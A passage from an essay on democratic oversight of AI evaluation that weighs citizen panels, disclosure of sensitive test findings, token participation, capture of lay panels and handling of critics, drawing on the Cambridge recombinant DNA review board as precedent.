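Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This is harsh on Australia, and a lack of evidence that comments had influence doesn't prove that they had none. They also put too much weight on low participation. They want governments to advertise consultations more widely, but millions of extra comments did not improve the decision on net neutrality. It would help more if officials had to publish a list of the main arguments they received, with an answer to each. A few people can write such a list in a few weeks. In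 OECD countries, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation.

### Objections to the remedies

The most common practical objection is that citizen panels are too slow. Evaluators often have weeks to test a model, whereas the Cambridge board took over four months. Much of that was due to scheduling, because its 100 hours of testimony and discussion would fit into two and a half working weeks if members were paid to attend full time. A panel also doesn't need to meet for each release. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening one in advance to set limits within which officials may act quickly in an emergency, and perhaps another to review afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits. A panel can't set limits for a danger it hasn't imagined, so officials would still need some discretion,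 and the later review would have to be thorough.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as the exact questions that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Institutions can keep those secret and still publish the method, the number of attempts, the way testers graded doubtful answers, and the conclusion. At present the companies decide what to cut from METR's reports. An independent official could do it instead, much as a judge rules on state secrets, and would have less reason to treat embarrassing findings as dangerous. Lay people can also see secret evidence. In the terrorism trial of Erol Incedal in London in 2014 and 2015, jurors heard much of the case behind closed doors and faced prison if they revealed it. Such an arrangement lets a few outsiders check the evidence, but everyone else has to trust them, which is a weaker form of the deference that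 Cristina Lafont objects to.

Token participation is a bigger danger than either of these because even a well-meaning institution can fall into it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* warns of online platforms that attract plenty of activity but give people no influence, and of AI simulations that replace citizens. Simulations cost less, but they remove the people who would ask why earlier advice was ignored. To prevent token participation, the sponsor should promise, before the panel meets, to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date and to give reasons for any refusal. Ministers and executives dislike this commitment because it limits their freedom, but a sponsor who won't make it should run an opinion poll instead.

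Lay panels can also be captured. A lottery makes it hard to buy the members beforehand, so a company would do better to influence what they read. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative people who would choose between constitutions for AI models after a three-month briefing. Experts in government and industry would compile the briefing materials. The laboratories would then have written some of the constitutions and helped write the materials the council used to choose among them. Cambridge avoided this by letting its board call witnesses from both sides and hire its own consultants. An AI panel could let critics and companies each choose some of the witnesses, and publish everything it was given to read. This would make hearings longer and let in some bad witnesses.

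The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a deeper doubt about relying on temporary panels. It favours studying lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. Unlike a disbanded panel, a trade union or political party can notice a broken promise two years later and punish somebody for it. Patients' groups had this advantage with drug regulators because they kept coming back. Permanent seats for such groups would help, but they would also bring in organisations with interests of their own.

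Some critics, such as David Sacks, will reject any reform, and a review body that keeps offering them concessions will waste its time. It should answer each of their arguments once, in public, and judge its success by whether it persuades people who hadn't made up their minds. The risk is that officials will also dismiss a persistent critic who has a new and correct point.

Cambridge handled this fairly well. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist George Wald still opposed the research when the board gave its verdict, and the council went ahead without him. But when companies wanted to use gene-splicing for commercial manufacture, which the board had never considered, the council reconvened the board in November 1980 (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).
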